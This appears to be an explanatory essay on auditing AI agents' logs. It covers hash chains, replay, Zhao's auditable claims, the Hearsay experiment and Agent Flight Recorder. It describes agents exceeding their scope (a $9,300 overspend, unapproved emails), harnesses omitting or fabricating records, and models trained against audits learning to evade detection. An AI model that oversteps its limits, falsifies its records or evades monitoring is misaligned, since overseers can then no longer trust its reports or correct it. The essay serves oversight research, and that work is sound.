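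In a log of four entries, an auditor can check the second with two other hashes, one for the first entry and one for the third and fourth combined. The auditor combines these with the second entry's hash and compares the result with the checkpoint. The tree for a log of n entries has about log₂ n levels, or about 20 for a million entries. A proof needs at most two hashes per level, because it may have to cover both the entry being checked and the newest one. For a million entries, that is at most about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. In a test with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that one entry was in the log, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

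The tree can also show that today's log is last week's log with new entries added. The operator supplies a few hashes from which the auditor can calculate both the old checkpoint and the new one, so the auditor doesn't have to keep a copy of the old log.

Each branch can also carry a label, such as the largest payment in it. An auditor can then request every logged payment over $1,000 and get proof that the operator hasn't held any back. The proof doesn't cover any payment the agent may have made that never reached the log.

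### Checking conduct by replay

An intact log doesn't show whether the behavior it records was correct. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to check this in networks of computers. Each computer logs the messages it receives and sends. Another computer, acting as a witness, feeds the logged inputs into a clean copy of the same software and compares the outputs with those in the log. Any difference shows that the first computer departed from its program.

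In one example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It lends 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client receives a normal reply, so neither alone can tell that the server has promised 13 units. Replaying the server's full log exposes the mistake. The server can't hide it by keeping a separate log for each client, because it has to sign a commitment to its log with every message. The clients pass these commitments to the witnesses, who check that they all fit a single log.

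Replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can turn that randomness off, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that the outputs of models hosted by a provider still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, and on a busy server that order changes with the number of requests handled together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

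*AGNT2* (2026) describes a marketplace in which agents pay each other for work. For language models, it marks auditing by re-execution as unavailable and relies instead on financial penalties and damage to an agent's reputation.

One alternative is to store the model's responses and rerun only the software around it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does this, storing each response under a hash of the request. A replay can then show what the harness should have done with the responses, but not whether the model gave them, so it will repeat any false response someone has put in the store. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that only two of ten workloads that used tools finished in this kind of replay, because the system didn't substitute stored tool responses for live ones.

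Another option is to make the model's output repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a server that generates text at normal speed, recalculates it in a fixed order, and releases it only after the two versions match. This would help auditors only if the model's provider used it. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model on a local computer, handling one request at a time from a fixed random seed, replayed exactly, so a school that ran its own model this way could reproduce the model's output exactly for an audit.

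An auditor could also accept a close match. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding that over 98% of tokens are identical when a model repeats its output with fixed settings. Checking for a close match can reveal that an operator has switched to a completely different model, but not that someone has made a small forgery. Changing one token in an answer of 1,000 leaves a 99.9% match, and that token might be a price. For prose, the paper lowers its threshold to a 10% match between characters. In its tests, texts from different providers' models matched by 11.4% on average, so this check could easily pass the wrong model.

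Even an exact replay shows only that the model would produce the same output again. If the agent spent $9,300, the replay will include the same overspending. Haeberlen and colleagues could treat their reference software as the definition of correct behaviour, whereas the school has to compare the agent's conduct with the scope the manager set.

### A valid log with a payment missing

Suppose the harness never logged the $9,300 payment. In the toy system, the other three payments form a chain that ends in 321. If the harness emailed 321 to the manager as a checkpoint, it would match the log. Forward integrity, a history tree and replay from that log would not reveal the omission either. The school's bank statement would reveal it, because the bank lists every payment from the account whether or not the harness logged it.

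*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that a claim that an agent followed a rule is auditable only if someone has specified four things beforehand: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and how to decide. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. The audit then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish a violation, and *supported* if they show that every relevant action was recorded and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

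Zhao's example is an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment in advance through an authorization server, which issues the agent's permissions. Separate teams run that server and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

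| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sent with a permission | A person approved it beforehand | Delivered | Complied |
| Second | Sent after a confirmation in the chat window | No permission | Delivered | Violation |
| Third | Sent, no permission mentioned | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth | No entry | No permission | Delivered | Undecidable |

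The second email contradicts the firm's claim if the server's log is complete for the relevant period. The user may have meant to approve the email, but the policy requires permission from the server, and the confirmation was recorded by the agent's own interface. Kodathala's off-host authorization similarly separates an agent from its permissions.

The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check even though the fourth email is missing from it. Zhao doesn't count that email as a violation, because a person could have sent it from the agent's account. The gateway should have recorded which program sent it.

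Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never support such a claim. In one possible history of March, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they would be identical too.

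The proof is sound, but it assumes that the gateway and the server are accurate and that neither the agent nor its team can control them. In a small company, one administrator might run all three systems, and the gateway's log would then add much less. Zhao invented the records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

### A second record outside the harness

Zhao cites an experiment that shows the same limit in working software. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, although a log outside the harness exposed every false record.

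The chain's failure is unsurprising because the harness calculated the hashes after determining the records' content. The test of the outside log was also easy, because Dai and colleagues knew what was false. Their later tests on unseen records are better evidence that the method works.

Their outside log records activity at the two points a harness must use to do anything. One part covers all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other covers the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. Software then compares the outside log with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the outside log were omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record were fabricated or altered.

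For the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before they made the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules fixed beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless condition, and after they extended the list of exceptions, only one false alarm remained. An auditor who applied the method to an unfamiliar harness might also get many false alarms at first.

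The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

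Reading a record carefully is no substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues altered some records in one place each, mixed them with unaltered ones, and gave them to three language models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
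| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

The models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run, and Claude named the fault in 91% of the main runs. All three models overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A principal who has one AI model review another's log may therefore get a confident, plausible explanation based on a false record.

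The outside log can also be wrong. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set the harness to change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log of model traffic, so the log contained the false results too. The log of programs still recorded the failures, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. However, it records only whether a program succeeded, not the text it produced, so it could miss subtler changes to a tool's final output.

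An operator who controls the outside log could also rewrite it. The model's provider may have another copy to compare it with. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched their log exactly. They could check this only because that provider stored the calls and let them retrieve them. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so an overnight run with several agents would be a much harder test.

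### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a purpose-built system that records more than a plain log. For each action, it records eight things: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran, what changed, what information the agent had read, which software versions it used, and which other agent had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and providers may forbid customers to log it.

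These details make an investigation much easier. In a simulated attack, a text search for checks on dangerous commands returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured record returned only that one. The comparison somewhat favors the system, since Bindschaedler and colleagues designed both the record and the questions.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches of 100, and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. In tests at ten positions in the log, a chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Adding a tree of hashes for each batch caught these changes, but only the published hashes revealed that an operator had kept two versions of the log.

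Recording an event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Recording 100,000 events therefore takes about five seconds and 51 megabytes. At the fees the paper assumes, publishing the hashes would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds unnoticed. Publishing a hash every ten events instead of every 100 would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23. Most of the workloads were synthetic, with only 38 events from real agents, but the overhead is so low that it could be several times higher without mattering much.

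Trust is a greater problem than cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that an intruder who controls the computer can write false new entries, and that the recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. They explicitly exclude a complete log from the system's goals. Lost entries cannot be recovered from the published hash, so somebody must keep a copy of the full log elsewhere. An operator could also delay publishing a hash to gain time to alter the log, unless an outsider is watching for late hashes.

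Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. That would make the recording harder to switch off, but they haven't built it. For now, the system is most useful when two organizations' agents deal with each other and neither organization trusts the other's log. For an internal audit, they say, storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. A school that only wants to check its own purchasing agent would gain more by comparing a simple log with its bank statement.

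### The European logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, amendments adopted in July 2026 start this duty on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The duty starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an agent that only buys laptops probably isn't high-risk.

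Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or an outside record, and it doesn't specify which records are needed to settle a particular claim. SWE-agent's records looked complete, so an operator could keep automatic logs and still miss important events. Technical standards may fill some of this gap, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

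A draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for agents' identities requires tamper-evident records, though a draft has no legal force. Zhao points out that its minimum list of fields includes the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields could not have checked the firm's claim about March. Zhao recommends that standards name a second system to record every important kind of action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and require that the two records be compared regularly.

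### What an audit can change

A court martial could end a captain's career, but an AI agent has no pay to lose, and its run is often over before the audit begins. Some models comply more when their instructions mention a fine on the company, but an audit is useful mainly for what people do with its findings.

If the manager finds an unwanted order on Friday morning, she can probably cancel it or return the laptops. If she checks the log once a month, the return period may have ended. An email can't be recalled once the wrong person has read it. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough where a fault can do permanent harm, such as deleting every copy of a file or paying out cash from a machine. An agent should need approval before it takes an action of that kind.

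An audit can also prevent the same mistake on the next run. If the log shows that a supplier's web page misled the agent, the school can block that page. If the harness dropped the manager's spending limit, a programmer can pin it. Until the school knows the cause, it can reduce the agent's budget or take away its access to the ordering account. Similarly, in Haeberlen and colleagues' system, if a computer doesn't answer a witness, the other computers stop dealing with it until it does.

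Retraining could correct a model's behaviour more widely, but usually only the developer can do it. A single school's log is unlikely to be enough, so the developer would need records of similar failures from many customers. The records would have to be accurate, since a model rewarded for a fabricated success could learn to fabricate more. Training a model against an audit can also teach it to avoid detection. The *Rent-Seeking* study described earlier found slight signs of this.

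The operator, unlike the agent, has money and a reputation to lose. Holding the operator liable gives it a reason to choose better models and set tighter limits, but also a reason to leave breaches out of the log. Suppose hiding a breach saves an operator $10,000 and auditors check half of all runs. If the auditors had only the operator's own log, no penalty would deter it from hiding the breach. A penalty of about $20,700 would be enough if they also had an outside log that the operator couldn't change and that caught 29 of every 30 omissions, the rate in Dai and colleagues' strictest test.

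When a verdict is undecidable, someone has to bear the doubt. An operator could avoid liability by losing records if the customer always bore it, but an honest company might be penalized for a failed disk if the operator always did. Zhao treats a lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping, so a contract could set a moderate penalty for the loss without assuming that it hid a violation. The penalty could be higher for records the operator had specifically promised to keep.

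Good records also protect honest operators. If the manager claimed she never approved a $9,300 purchase, a signed approval on a server outside the operator's control could show that she had. An operator might therefore pay for an outside record even where no law requires one.
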